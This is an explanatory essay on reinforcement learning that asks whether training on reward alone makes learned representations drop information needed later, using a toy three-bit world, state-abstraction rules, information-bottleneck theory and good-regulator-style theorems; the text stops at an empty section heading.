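# Why training on reward alone can produce brittle representations, and whether objectives that preserve information help

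## What a representation keeps, and what a reward asks it to keep

Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward, a number that scores each step. When the agent is a neural network that takes in camera images or game screens, it must learn both to reduce the input to a usable representation and to choose actions from that representation. If reward is the only training signal, the network may discard information that doesn't affect reward. The agent can then do well on the task it trained on but badly after the furniture in a room is moved or the goal changes. One proposed remedy is to train the network on an additional task, for example rebuilding its input or predicting what it will see next, in the hope that its representation will keep information that no reward has yet made useful.

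### Agents and encoders

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) defines it as a set of states s, a set of actions a, a transition rule P(s′|s,a) that gives the probability of the next state, a reward function R(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives earlier rewards more weight. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The goal of training is to find a policy with the highest expected return, where the return from time t is r(t) + γr(t+1) + γ²r(t+2) and so on.

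Agents rarely observe the state directly. When an observation leaves out part of the state, they also need earlier observations to work out what state they are in. Agents for Atari games, for example, often take in the last few screens together because a single image doesn't show which way the ball is moving.

The encoder is the part of the network that turns an observation X into a list of numbers Z, called the representation. Later parts of the network, called heads, use Z to compute an action or a value, which is the return expected from that point on. In end-to-end training, the error signal from the reward passes back through the heads and shapes the encoder too. Echchahed and Castro give the example of a self-driving car, whose representation should keep the positions of other vehicles and the state of the traffic lights but not the colour of the buildings or the species of the roadside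 trees, which are visible but irrelevant. They also note that a representation with too much information slows learning and can hinder the agent from reaching the best policy, whereas one with too little makes the best policy impossible to reach.

### A world of three bits

In a very small example world, each frame (the observation at one time step) shows three bits, A, B and N, each set by a fair coin toss. A and B keep their values for a whole episode (one run of the task from start to finish), while N is redrawn at every step. The agent outputs 0 or 1. Its action doesn't affect the bits, and the reward is 1 if the action equals A and 0 otherwise. An agent that reads A earns 1 at every step, and an agent that guesses earns 0.5 on average.

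Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. With eight equally likely frames, H(X) = log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The mutual information between two variables is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, write it as I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. If a code Z stores only A, someone who knows Z still has four candidate frames, or 2 bits of uncertainty, so I(X;Z) = 3 − 2 = 1 bit.

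Reversibly relabelling a code doesn't change its mutual information with another variable, so a code that stores the opposite of A holds the same bit as one that stores A. Processing can't add information, a result known as the data processing inequality. If Z is computed from X, then I(Z;Y) can be at most I(X;Y), and each later layer can hold no more information about Y than the layer before it. Once an encoder has dropped B, no downstream head, however large, can compute B from Z.

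### Sufficient for what

A representation Z of an input X is sufficient for a target Y when it keeps all the information X has about Y. Achille and Soatto (2016), in *Information Dropout*, write this condition as I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y) and call a sufficient representation minimal when I(X;Z) is as small as the condition allows. For exact codes, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby equivalently describe the minimal sufficient representation as the coarsest grouping of the inputs that loses no information about the target.

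The coarsest grouping that determines the correct action splits the eight frames into two groups of four, one for each value of A. This is the smallest reward-sufficient code, and it uses 1 bit. A code for predicting the next frame needs 2 bits, one for A and one for B, because both will still be there at the next step. It can drop N, since the present N doesn't help predict the next one. A code from which a decoder can rebuild the present frame needs all three bits.

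Whether a code is sufficient depends on what it must predict, and can also depend on how predictions are scored, as Sevetlidis (2026) shows in *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning*. Suppose a yes-or-no label has a 55% chance of being "yes" for one input and a 95% chance for another. If the score counts only right and wrong answers, the best answer is "yes" for both, so a code can merge the two inputs. If the score depends on the stated probability, the code must keep them distinct. Sevetlidis also proves that a minimal code with unneeded information added is still sufficient, though no longer minimal. So a code that holds both A and B is still sufficient for the reward on A.

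Choosing the best action can take less information than predicting the reward. *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping* (2021) describes a grid world in which the agent earns 1 on reaching the rightmost column. Moving right is the best action everywhere, so an agent can act optimally even with a code that merges all the squares. A code for predicting discounted future reward must distinguish the columns, because they are at different distances from the reward. If the agent moves to a second environment and its code stays fixed, it can learn the new task from the column code but not from the merged one. In the three-bit world, choosing the best action and predicting the reward for each action require the same information, A.

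Codes for prediction can also hold more information than they need. *Your Probabilistic JEPA Is Secretly a Hidden Markov Model* (2026) studies networks that predict their own future representation, and compares three codes for a small artificial process. A code that stored only the current symbol lacked information needed to predict the next step, and adding the previous symbol supplied it. A four-state code and an eight-state code were both sufficient, and only an added pressure towards compression favoured the smaller one.

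### The information bottleneck

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) gave the standard formula for that pressure in *The information bottleneck method*. They argued that compression alone doesn't determine which information is relevant. A transcript of speech takes far fewer bits than the sound wave and preserves all the words, but it would be the wrong thing to keep for a system that identifies speakers. They therefore used a second variable, Y, to define what is relevant, and looked for a short code for the signal X that preserves as much information as possible about Y.

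In the form that Dubois, Kiela and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck*, use, the encoder should minimise

−I(Z;Y) + β I(X;Z).

The first term falls as the code holds more information about the target. The second adds a penalty of β, which is zero or more, for every bit the code holds about the input, whether or not that bit is useful. (Tishby and colleagues put the multiplier on the other term, so their β is the reciprocal of this one.) Achille and Soatto point out that the solution becomes the minimal sufficient representation as β approaches zero but stays positive.

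The three-bit world is small enough to calculate the formula's values by hand. The entries below are those values, which are to be minimised, for four codes and three targets.

| The code keeps | I(X;Z) | Y = correct action (A) | Y = next frame | Y = present frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 bits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 bit | −1 + β | −1 + β | −1 + β |
| A and B | 2 bits | −1 + 2β | −2 + 2β | −2 + 2β |
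| A, B and N | 3 bits | −1 + 3β | −2 + 3β | −3 + 3β |

When the penalty per bit, β, is between 0 and 1, the best code is A alone in the first target column, A and B in the second, and the whole frame in the third. When β is above 1, the penalty for each bit exceeds its benefit, so the best code is empty. When β = 0, there is no penalty, and every code that contains A ties at −1 in the first target column.

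Ordinary reward training does not explicitly penalize a code for using more bits, so the formula alone does not determine which of the tied codes a network will learn. Concluding that it will learn the small one requires further premises about how training works. Achille and Soatto similarly say that cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, enforces sufficiency but does not explicitly enforce minimality.

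Dubois and colleagues list other limits of the bottleneck. Mutual information is hard to estimate from a finite sample. Good performance on new data also doesn't require a small I(X;Z), since invertible networks discard nothing and still perform strongly. And because reversible relabelling leaves mutual information unchanged, it doesn't measure how easily a head can read the code. Suppose that one code stores A and B, and another stores A and a bit for whether A and B differ. Both hold 2 bits and determine B exactly. But a linear head, which only weighs and adds its inputs, can read B from the first code and gets at most three cases in four right on the second. Dubois and colleagues therefore define sufficiency relative to a family of heads, so a code counts as sufficient only if a head in that family can read the needed information from it.

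### When the reward moves to B

Now let the reward pay for matching B, and let the encoder stay exactly as the first reward left it, while a new head trains on the encoder's output. This is frozen transfer. With a code that keeps only A, the new head has nothing to work with: B is an independent coin toss, so any rule based on A matches it half the time, and the agent earns 0.5 on average. A head on either of the larger codes can earn 1. (The 0.5 assumes that the agent acts on the code alone. An agent that could remember which of its earlier actions paid would work B out after a single step.)

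"Can earn" here means with a newly trained head. If the old head stays in place too, all three agents keep outputting A and average 0.5. Keeping B in the code makes it possible to train a head on that code for the new task.

Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Less Information Pay?*, analyze a closely related example with four equally likely states, labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11. They score each of the fifteen possible groupings of the states on three tasks: naming the left bit, naming the right bit, and telling whether the two differ. The grouping that keeps only the left bit scores 1 on the first task and 1/2 on each of the others. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, but results for four states are easy to check by hand.

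Their example also shows that a code holding more bits can score lower. Suppose a code merges 00 with 10 and keeps 01 and 11 separate. Half the time it identifies the state exactly (2 bits), and half the time it leaves two candidates (1 bit), so it holds 1.5 bits on average. It scores only 3/4 on the left bit, where the 1-bit code is perfect, so which distinctions a code keeps matters more than how many. In general, splitting a code's groups further can never lower the best score available from it, provided the extra detail carries no penalty. In practice, Echchahed and Castro warn, the extra detail may lengthen training.

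### Three kinds of change

A trained agent can face other changes besides a change of reward. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) distinguishes the environment e, such as a particular kitchen or office, from the task g. The transitions and observations depend on e, and the reward depends on g. Either e or g can change while the other stays the same.

A change of layout alters the configuration of the environment but not the reward rule, as with the same errand in an unfamiliar kitchen. Layout generalisation is performance under such a change. In the three-bit world, the configuration is the pair of values A and B. Suppose A equals B in every training episode. A code that stores B and ignores A would earn full reward throughout training, but nothing in the first episode where the two differ. The code is sufficient for the training episodes but not for the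 new one, because sufficiency depends on the distribution of inputs as well as the target. A wider range of training layouts would have exposed the mistake.

The reward can change while the environment stays the same, for example from matching A to matching B. Reward generalisation is how well an agent performs after such a change. Training on more layouts would not help, because an agent could see every combination of A and B thousands of times and still have no use for B until the reward depends on it.

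The remaining kind of change is in a nuisance variable, such as a moving background or the colour of the buildings in the driving example. In the three-bit world, N could stick at 1 after training. This wouldn't affect a code that omits N, so discarding information protects against this kind of change. The reconstruction code is at risk because it keeps N, and a head trained on it may have learned to rely on a chance correlation between N and the reward in a small training sample. Achille and Soatto name this as a cause of poor generalisation in flexible networks.

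Definitions of "nuisance" vary, and the difference matters once rewards can change. Achille and Soatto use the word for whatever does not bear on the task at hand, which would make B a nuisance under the first reward. Dittadi (2022), in *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations*, adds that such a factor may be irrelevant only by coincidence and may matter for another task. It is safer to reserve the word for variables that matter for no task of interest, which includes N but not B. An encoder trained on the first reward alone has no basis for distinguishing the two, since neither affects its score. A code for predicting future frames separates them because B persists from frame to frame and N does not. Persistence suggests that a variable may matter but does not prove it, since a scratch on the camera lens also persists.

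### Frozen encoders and retrained ones

Dittadi distinguishes two ways of reusing a learned representation. One treats the encoder as a black box and trains only what is built on top of it. The other, fine-tuning, keeps training the encoder on the new task. How much harm comes from having dropped B depends heavily on which one the agent uses.

Under frozen transfer, no amount of experience lifts the ceiling of 0.5. If the encoder can retrain, the error signal can bring B into the code, because B is on the screen in every frame and the new reward depends on it. The agent that had kept only A then ends up earning 1 like the others, but needs extra episodes to get there. *Reward-Predictive Clustering* (2022) describes this situation for codes that predict reward. If what they encode is irrelevant to a later task, the agent has to go back to the original high-dimensional state and learn a new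 representation. *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the opposite case, where an agent with a suitable code only has to fit a new function on a small set of latent states instead of learning the whole mapping from scratch.

The value of that saving depends on how hard it is to gather experience. A fast simulator may run a few thousand more episodes with almost no effort. Zhu notes that exploration on a physical robot is slow and expensive and can break things. In an intermediate case, the encoder can still retrain, but the agent can no longer observe the information. Suppose B appeared only in the first frame of each episode and the agent's memory had stored only A. No later frame in that episode would show B again, although training on further episodes could still teach the memory to store it.

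### A family of remedies

Sufficiency objectives are a family of training terms added to make a representation keep more than the current reward needs. Most are auxiliary losses, which train the same encoder alongside the reward objective. *Beyond Isolation* (2026) names three common types: reconstructing observations, predicting future latent states (the self-predictive approach, in which the network predicts its own future representations), and contrastive estimation, where the network learns to pick out the true future or a matching view from among false ones. Other sufficiency objectives have the network predict many reward-like quantities at once, so that a later reward is more likely to resemble something it has already had to predict. Some agents combine several kinds of prediction. For example, MR.Q, an agent that *Beyond Isolation* builds on, trains its encoder to predict the reward,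 how the state will change, and whether the episode is about to end. Many of these losses are also used in world models, which are learned models that predict how the environment will change, usually given the agent's actions. Echchahed and Castro's survey treats auxiliary tasks, contrastive methods and non-contrastive methods as separate classes, and they shouldn't be expected to behave alike. Even in the three-bit world, different losses keep different bits. Reconstruction forces the code to keep N as well as B, while next-frame prediction needs only A and B. Adding a second head that must predict whether an action matches B would also keep A and B, but only because someone guessed in advance that B might matter. Showing that a particular loss is certain to keep a particular bit requires a proof about that loss.

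## The theoretical case that training on one reward discards needed information

The argument that training on a single reward produces a brittle representation has four premises:

1. Indifference: the best behaviour under the training reward doesn't depend on some of the variables that the agent observes.
2. Removal: training takes those variables out of the representation, or never puts them in.
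3. Later need: the agent later meets a task or a setting in which those variables matter.
4. Costly recovery: the agent can't get the variables back cheaply.

The argument needs all four premises to conclude that reward-driven compression (the loss from a representation of information that the training reward does not need) will hurt the agent later. Indifference can be proved or disproved once the environment and the reward are fully described. Removal is a claim about what real networks do, so only measurement can settle it. For later need, we can prove that a code which merges two inputs will fail any task that requires different answers for them, but whether such a task comes up depends on how people use the agent. Costly recovery can be proved if the encoder stays frozen, but if the encoder can retrain, the difficulty of recovery has to be measured.

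### Which states a reward allows a code to merge

A state abstraction sorts the states of a Markov decision process into groups and treats all the states in a group as one. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, put five rules for doing this in order, from the strictest to the loosest. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the formal definitions. Q^π(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following policy π afterwards, Q\*(s,a) is the same quantity when the agent acts optimally afterwards, and V\*(s) is the highest Q\* available in s. Two states s₁ and s₂ may share a group

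- under model irrelevance, if R(s₁,a) = R(s₂,a) for every action a, and each action has the same probability of leading into each group from both states;
- under Q^π-irrelevance, if Q^π(s₁,a) = Q^π(s₂,a) for every action and every policy (more exactly, every policy that acts alike throughout a group);
- under Q\*-irrelevance, if Q\*(s₁,a) = Q\*(s₂,a) for every action;
- under a\*-irrelevance, if the same action is best in both and V\*(s₁) = V\*(s₂);
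- under π\*-irrelevance, if the same action is best in both.

Li and colleagues proved that any grouping that satisfies one rule also satisfies all the looser ones. Some papers, including *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), call the strictest kind of grouping, model irrelevance, a bisimulation. However, *On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds* finds that model irrelevance implies bisimulation but not the reverse.

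A building with six rooms illustrates what information each rule discards. The agent can go left or right, and the discount factor is ½. In room 1, going left gives a reward of 1, going right gives 0, and either move ends the episode. Each row of the table loosens the rule and adds one more room to room 1's group. Where the table doesn't mention going right, that move gives a reward of 0 and ends the episode.

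| Rule | Room that joins the group | What the code no longer shows |
|---|---|---|
| model irrelevance | room 2: identical to room 1 except for blue walls | the colour of the walls |
| Q^π-irrelevance | room 3: left pays 0 and leads to a chamber where both actions pay 2 | when the reward arrives |
| Q\*-irrelevance | room 4: left pays 0 and leads to a chamber where left pays 2 and right pays 0 | the cost of a mistake later on |
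| a\*-irrelevance | room 5: left pays 1 and right pays −10 | the cost of a mistake now |
| π\*-irrelevance | room 6: left pays 5 | how much the room is worth |

Going left in room 3 is worth 1 because the reward of 2 arrives one step later and the discount halves it. Going left in room 4 is also worth 1, but only if the agent also goes left in the chamber.

Adding room 6 can make planning fail. Suppose a junction leads to room 1 on one side and room 6 on the other, with no reward along either path. A planner that uses the merged code assigns both paths the same value, because both lead to the same group, so it may send the agent to room 1, where the reward is 1. Walsh, Li and Littman state in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* that planning on any of the first four kinds of grouping gives a policy that is optimal in the full environment, while planning on a π\*-irrelevance grouping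 can give a worse one. The merged code still has enough information to carry out the best policy, which is to take the path to room 6 at the junction and go left in every room, but not enough to find that policy by comparing values. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates action values from experience, can go wrong on such a grouping for the same reason.

Walsh and colleagues also analyse a grid world whose state variables are the positions X and Y, a colour and a counter. One action raises the colour and another raises the counter, but neither helps the agent reach its goal. Raising the counter always gives a reward of −1, so the counter's current value affects nothing and a Q\*-irrelevance grouping drops it. Raising the colour gives a lower reward when the colour is already high, so the Q\* grouping has to keep the colour. The a\* grouping drops the colour because raising it is never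 the best action. The π\* grouping keeps only X, and planning with only X gives a suboptimal policy.

None of the five rules requires a code to keep a variable that only a later reward depends on. Model irrelevance, the strictest, preserves everything about the environment's dynamics that bears on the current reward. In the three-bit world, where the reward is for matching A, any two frames with the same A give the same reward for each action and lead to the same groups. Model irrelevance therefore allows a code to merge frames with different values of B. The requirement is weaker still when actions tie, because Sevetlidis counts a code as sufficient if it supports at least one best action for each input. The code need not record that another action would have done equally well.

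*Option Transfer and SMDP Abstraction with Successor Features* (2021) tested such groupings in a simulated four-room world with objects. Groupings built from the Q\* values or best actions of one task, such as finding a key, gave worse plans when the reward changed. A grouping built without using any reward performed well under both the original and the changed reward.

An agent can therefore safely ignore any variable that affects neither the reward nor anything that leads to it. However, these proofs don't show that a network will merge states that differ only in such a variable.

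### When a later task needs a distinction that the code has merged

A code can become insufficient when the standard for a good answer changes, even if the environment and the inputs stay the same. *Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients* (Sevetlidis, 2026) studies this case for prediction problems, where a rule called a loss scores predictions and lower scores are better. Choosing an action for an immediate reward has the same form, with the negative of the reward as the loss.

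Each loss defines a grouping of the inputs, which Sevetlidis calls its Bayes quotient. When every input has a single best answer, two inputs are in the same group exactly when they share that answer. If the loss counts wrong labels, the best answer is the most probable label. If the loss is squared error, it is the mean. Log loss is −log p, where p is the probability the predictor gave to the label that occurred, and its best answer is the full list of label probabilities. Log loss therefore usually has the finest grouping of the three.

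One loss strictly refines another when its grouping keeps all the other's distinctions and adds at least one. Sevetlidis proves that a code that is minimal for the coarser loss is then insufficient for the finer one. The minimal code has the same value for some inputs that need different answers under the finer loss. A head receives only the code, so it must give those inputs the same answer. This holds for heads of any size, including the linear heads that researchers often use to evaluate frozen encoders.

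The two rewards in the three-bit world don't fit this pattern, because neither A nor B refines the other. But the argument still holds if the new task requires even one distinction that the old code lacks. This is true when the reward changes from A to B, and also when it changes from A to a task that needs both bits.

For log loss, the penalty has an exact size. With code Z and label Y, the best forecast after seeing Z is the distribution of Y given Z, and its average loss is the remaining uncertainty H(Y|Z). With the full input, the average loss falls to H(Y|X). The difference is

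H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X) = I(Y;X|Z),

the information about Y that the input holds and the code does not. If Z keeps only A and the new label is B, then H(Y|Z) is 1 bit, H(Y|X) is 0, and the penalty is the whole bit. If Z keeps B as well, the penalty is 0.

Sevetlidis first checked the formula on a small artificial problem. Each input had a sign and a level from 1 to 5. The sign determined which of two labels was more probable, and the level determined how probable it was, from 55% to 95%. A code that kept only the sign gave the same 75% accuracy as the full input, but its log loss was higher, at 0.5624 nats (units based on natural logarithms) compared with 0.5040 for the full input. The formula predicted a gap of 0.0585, and the measured gap over 300 repetitions was 0.0584.

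That agreement confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show what training would produce, because Sevetlidis built the code by hand. In a second experiment, a network learned its own code for a similar problem with ten levels. The encoder had to pass everything through a single number, with random noise added to it during training. The network was trained with a hinge loss, which depended only on getting the right label by a margin, so T was of no use. Sevetlidis then froze the encoder and trained a new head under log loss.

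| Predictor | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| network trained on the full input under log loss | 0.749 | 0.499 |
| new head on the frozen encoder | 0.749 | 0.516 |
| encoder and head fine-tuned together | 0.749 | 0.500 |
| best possible forecast from S alone | 0.750 | 0.562 |

The penalty for using the frozen encoder was 0.017 nats, which didn't show up in accuracy. A code that kept only S would have had a penalty of 0.063 nats, so even with a bottleneck one number wide and noise in training, the encoder's penalty was only about a quarter of that. The 0.017 may also overstate the information lost. A single real number can in principle take a different value for each of the twenty possible inputs, so some of the penalty could come from a head that decoded the number imperfectly.

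The experiment also bears on how hard it is to recover discarded information. Fine-tuning removed almost the whole penalty, because T was still in the input and the encoder could learn to pass it on. But fine-tuning used 12,000 examples, as many as the original training, and a network trained from scratch under log loss did just as well. The result therefore shows that recovery is possible, but not that it can be done with little data. Recovery looked less complete in a further test on photographs, where the encoder first learned to predict only the label most people chose and then had to predict the spread of people's labels. Log loss was 0.936 with the encoder frozen and 0.870 after fine-tuning, against 0.769 for an encoder trained on the spread from the start. With only three runs per method, the error ranges are wide, and those of the frozen and fine-tuned encoders overlap.

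The information an agent will need later also depends on which tasks are likely to follow. Walsh and colleagues propose an algorithm that solves several source tasks and keeps any variable that at least one of them requires. Its guarantees hold when there are many source tasks. The authors warn that the chosen variables may be insufficient when there are few source tasks or when the new task is rare. An agent trained on one reward in effect has a single source task.

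### A change of inputs: classifiers trained on one domain

A later situation can also change the inputs. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) considers a classifier trained on images from one domain, such as microscope slides of colon tissue. Because every training image is a slide, recognising an image as a slide doesn't help tell the classes apart, so training gives the classifier no reason to use that information. But the classifier needs it to flag a chest X-ray as foreign if it is later given one.

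Their theorem divides the input into domain features x_d and class features x_y, which are independent of each other. The domain is constant in training. The representation must be sufficient for the label Y and must minimise

I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y),

the information bottleneck with β on the second term. Under these assumptions I(x_d;Z) = 0, meaning that the code holds nothing about the domain features. Any information about x_d would raise the first term without helping with the label.

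Yang and colleagues prove that if training reaches the minimal sufficient code, the domain features are lost. They describe this collapse as an inevitable result of supervised training on one domain, which is more than they prove, because the theorem assumes the bottleneck and an ordinary classification loss has no term for I(X;Z). They also note that real conditions, such as a very large network without regularisation, may not enforce the minimal code.

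In the experiments, they trained classifiers on eleven single-domain datasets, including tissue slides, satellite images and yoga poses. They withheld a third of the classes in each dataset, then tested how well various detectors flagged images from the withheld classes and from datasets in other domains, such as handwritten digits. They scored each detector by its false alarm rate when its threshold was set to catch 95% of true cases, so lower is better.

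The comparison most relevant to removal uses DINOv2, an image network pretrained on a wide variety of pictures. A detector that measured distances to the nearest training images in the frozen network's representation had a false-alarm rate of 0.9% for foreign images, averaged over ten of the datasets. After the network was fine-tuned on the class labels of a single domain, the rate for the same kind of detector rose to 25.4%. Its rate for withheld classes fell from 79.7% to 61.9%. Training on the labels thus made differences between classes easier to detect but differences between domains harder to detect.

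Domain information that is harder to detect may still be present. In a different network trained on colon slides, a detector that used only the classifier's confidence had a 53.0% false-alarm rate for foreign images, while a nearest-neighbour detector using the same network's features had a rate of 13.2%. The second detector could not have done this well if the features held no domain information. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure I(x_d;Z), and that a detector can perform badly on a representation that still holds plenty of domain information. Adding a frozen DINOv2 as a first check reduced the 13.2% to 0.2%, which they take as strong support for the theory. This result shows that the frozen network has usable domain information, but not how much the trained classifier has lost.

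### Why removal is the weakest premise

Both theorems about later need concern minimal or nearly minimal codes. Ordinary reward training requires only sufficiency and does not penalise I(X;Z), so a code that keeps A, B and N scores as well as one that keeps only A. Sevetlidis makes the same point about loss functions, which determine the best predictions but not what else the representation may hold. He lists architecture, bottlenecks, regularisation and optimisation biases as ways compression might still arise.

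Before training, the code usually already contains information about B. Suppose the code is a single number, the sum of the three bits after multiplying each by a random weight. The eight frames then almost always produce eight different numbers, so B can be recovered from the code. If the head learns to respond only to A, the reward may provide no error signal that would change the weight on B, in which case something other than the reward has to shrink it.

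Limited capacity is the simplest possible reason for discarding information. A code that can take only two values can store A and nothing else. But neural networks usually represent an input with hundreds of numbers, and even the one-number code in Sevetlidis's experiment kept some of the information its task didn't need. Capacity becomes a constraint when the observation contains far more information than the code can hold, as when a detailed image has to be stored in a small memory.

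Noise limits the code's capacity, so training on reward for A can weaken the signal for B, but it may stop well short of erasing it. Suppose A and B are each +1 or −1, and the code is A + cB plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, the amount in Sevetlidis's experiment. If c is 0.9, a head that reads A from the sign of the noisy code is wrong about one time in eight, because B often brings the code close to zero. Training on reward for A will therefore push c down. By the time c reaches 0.5, errors on A have fallen to about 2 in 10,000 and there is little left to gain, yet a head could still read B correctly more than 99.9% of the time. A loss that also rewards a wide margin would push c lower.

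Regularisation, which penalises large weights, can weaken connections that the reward doesn't maintain. With the learning rate and weight decay that Sevetlidis used, the penalty alone would shrink a weight by less than 0.2% over the longest training run he allowed. Stronger decay or much longer training could have a larger effect.

The remaining candidate is a bias towards features that are easy to learn. Suppose again that the reward depends on A but A and B always agree in training, and that B is a large bright square on the screen while A is a faint mark in one corner. A network may learn to use B first. Once the agent earns nearly full reward that way, hardly any error signal remains to train the encoder to pick out A, so it never learns to do so. This explanation requires no pressure towards small codes and may be the most plausible one for large networks, but it is an informal argument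 about how training proceeds and is not proven as the theorems are.

Another of Sevetlidis's experiments suggests that an encoder can lose some of the information its loss does not use and still keep much of it. The inputs were synthetic images of simple shapes. A shape's horizontal position determined which label was more probable, while its size, which had five levels, affected only how probable that label was. He trained some encoders with a hinge loss, which makes no use of size, and others with log loss, which does. He then used small probes to predict size from each encoder's frozen codes. The probes were right 42% to 47% of the time on the hinge-loss codes and about 49% of the time on the log-loss codes, compared with 20% for guessing.

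Other results better fit the view that training removes information. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Discriminability-Transferability Trade-Off*, trained an image classifier on a hundred classes, saved its encoder after every pass through the data, and trained a new classifier on each frozen copy for two other image datasets. Performance on the original dataset improved throughout training, but accuracy on the other two peaked around the middle and then fell. Cui and colleagues attribute the fall to over-compression, and their estimates of mutual information declined over the same period. The falling accuracy alone could also mean that the information remained but in a form the new classifier could no longer use. Distinguishing between these explanations requires measurements inside the network.

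## Proofs about what a broadly capable agent must retain

Li, Walsh, Littman and Sevetlidis start from a code and work out which tasks it can't support. Other theorems start from an agent that performs well, often on many goals or in many environments, and derive what information it must hold. If broad competence requires some piece of information, an agent that discarded that information because its training reward didn't need it can't be broadly competent. How much this implies for training depends on the assumptions, which differ a good deal from proof to proof.

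### The good regulator theorem

The earliest result comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered a regulator that responds to a system it can't control, as a thermostat responds to the weather. The system's state S varies at random with fixed probabilities. The regulator's response R may depend on S and may be partly random. S and R together determine the outcome Z, such as the temperature of a room. An optimal regulator minimizes H(Z), the entropy of the outcome.

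The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator chooses R as a function of S, so it always responds to the same system state in the same way. Suppose that in some state a regulator sometimes makes a response that leads to outcome z₁ and sometimes one that leads to z₂. If z₁ is at least as common as z₂ overall, always choosing the response that leads to z₁ makes the outcomes more lopsided, which lowers the entropy, so the original regulator wasn't optimal. An optimal regulator may still randomise between responses that have the same outcome, but a simpler regulator would get the same result without randomising. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) gives an example with three equally likely system states and a regulator that tosses a coin in one of them. The outcome is z₁ five times in six and z₃ once in six, an entropy of 0.65 bits. If the regulator always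 chose the response that leads to z₁ instead of tossing a coin, the entropy would be 0.

The proof is valid, but its definition of "model" is very weak. In the three-bit world, let S be the frame, R the action and Z the reward. An agent that always outputs A always earns 1, so H(Z) = 0 and the agent counts as a model of the frame, even though it ignores B and N. An agent that always outputs the opposite of A also qualifies, because its reward is always 0. A regulator that only repeated one response would qualify too if that response led to the same outcome in every state. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, concludes that the theorem gives no evidence that good agents need internal models, because its definition covers systems that don't use one. Conant and Ashby noted that some optimal regulators aren't models, though they called those regulators unnecessarily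 complex.

In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a more general version that makes the weakness explicit. In their setting, an agent regulates successfully if, from suitable starting points, the combined state of agent and environment stays forever inside a set that an observer has labelled good. They prove that the observer can then interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about the environment, which the agent updates as sensor readings arrive. But these beliefs depend partly on the observer's choice of the good set, and they can be trivial. Virgo and colleagues use this to explain why many simple robots and simulated creatures do their tasks with no apparent model.

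### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objected that the original proof shows only that a good regulator behaves like one that first works out S and then acts on it. The regulator's internals could be quite different. He looked for conditions that would force the information to exist inside the regulator, and found them by splitting its task into stages:

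1. The regulator observes X, which is evidence about the system state S.
2. It stores a memory M computed from X, and can't look at X again.
3. It learns which game it is playing, meaning which payoffs apply.
4. It chooses an action from M and the game alone.

Suppose that the regulator plays every possible game optimally and that M holds as little information as this allows. Suppose also that whenever two observations imply different probabilities for S, the best play differs in at least one game. Then M is equivalent to P(S|X), the probability of each system state given the observation.

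The proof has two halves. If two observations give the same probabilities for S, they pose the same problem in every game, so the regulator can play identically after either one and a minimal memory merges them. If they give different probabilities, there is some game in which the regulator must act differently. It has only M and the game to act on, so M must differ. (Wentworth assumes that the optimal strategy is unique and sketches how to drop this.)

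In the three-bit version, the agent sees one frame, the screen goes dark, and the agent learns only then whether the reward is for matching A or B. To earn a reward of 1 in both games, the agent must keep both bits in memory. It can drop N because neither game depends on it.

Richness is hard to satisfy when evidence is uncertain. Suppose the camera sometimes misreads B, so that the probability that B = 1 is 60% after one kind of frame and 90% after another. When the game is to match B, the best guess is 1 after both, so the memory doesn't have to distinguish them. It does have to distinguish them if the game also offers a safe payoff of 0.75, because the agent should take the safe payoff at 60% and guess at 90%. To force the memory to hold exact probabilities, the set of games needs a game like this for every pair of probabilities that can arise.

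The requirement that M be as small as possible is needed only to show that the memory drops N. The proof that the memory must keep A and B doesn't use it, so even a large network under no pressure to compress must keep them, provided it plays every game optimally. The proofs about discarding information are more limited, because they apply only to minimal or nearly minimal codes. But two of the other conditions are essential here. With only one game, the theorem requires no more than the reward-sufficient code. And if the frame stays on the screen until the agent acts, the agent doesn't need a memory at all.

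### Agents that adapt to changed environments

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, replaced the choice of games with changes to the environment itself. Their agent receives a label for the change, such as a new value for a variable or a new rule for setting it, and responds with a policy. They proved that if the agent does nearly as well as possible (has low regret) across a sufficiently rich family of such changes, it must have learned an approximate causal model of the environment. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, describe the idea of the proof as recovering the model by querying the agent with different inputs and observing which policy it returns.

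A causal model contains more than the probabilities of what happens next. Suppose a room's temperature and the reading on its thermometer both change within one time step. A table of the probabilities for each pair of next values is enough to plan for any goal in that room, but it doesn't show whether the temperature drives the reading or the reading drives the temperature. The agent needs to know this to predict what happens to the room if someone jams the thermometer at 30 degrees. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) use an argument of this form in *General agents contain world models* to conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. An agent could therefore know everything it needs to adapt to new goals and still fail when the environment changes.

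### Recovering a model from an agent that follows goals

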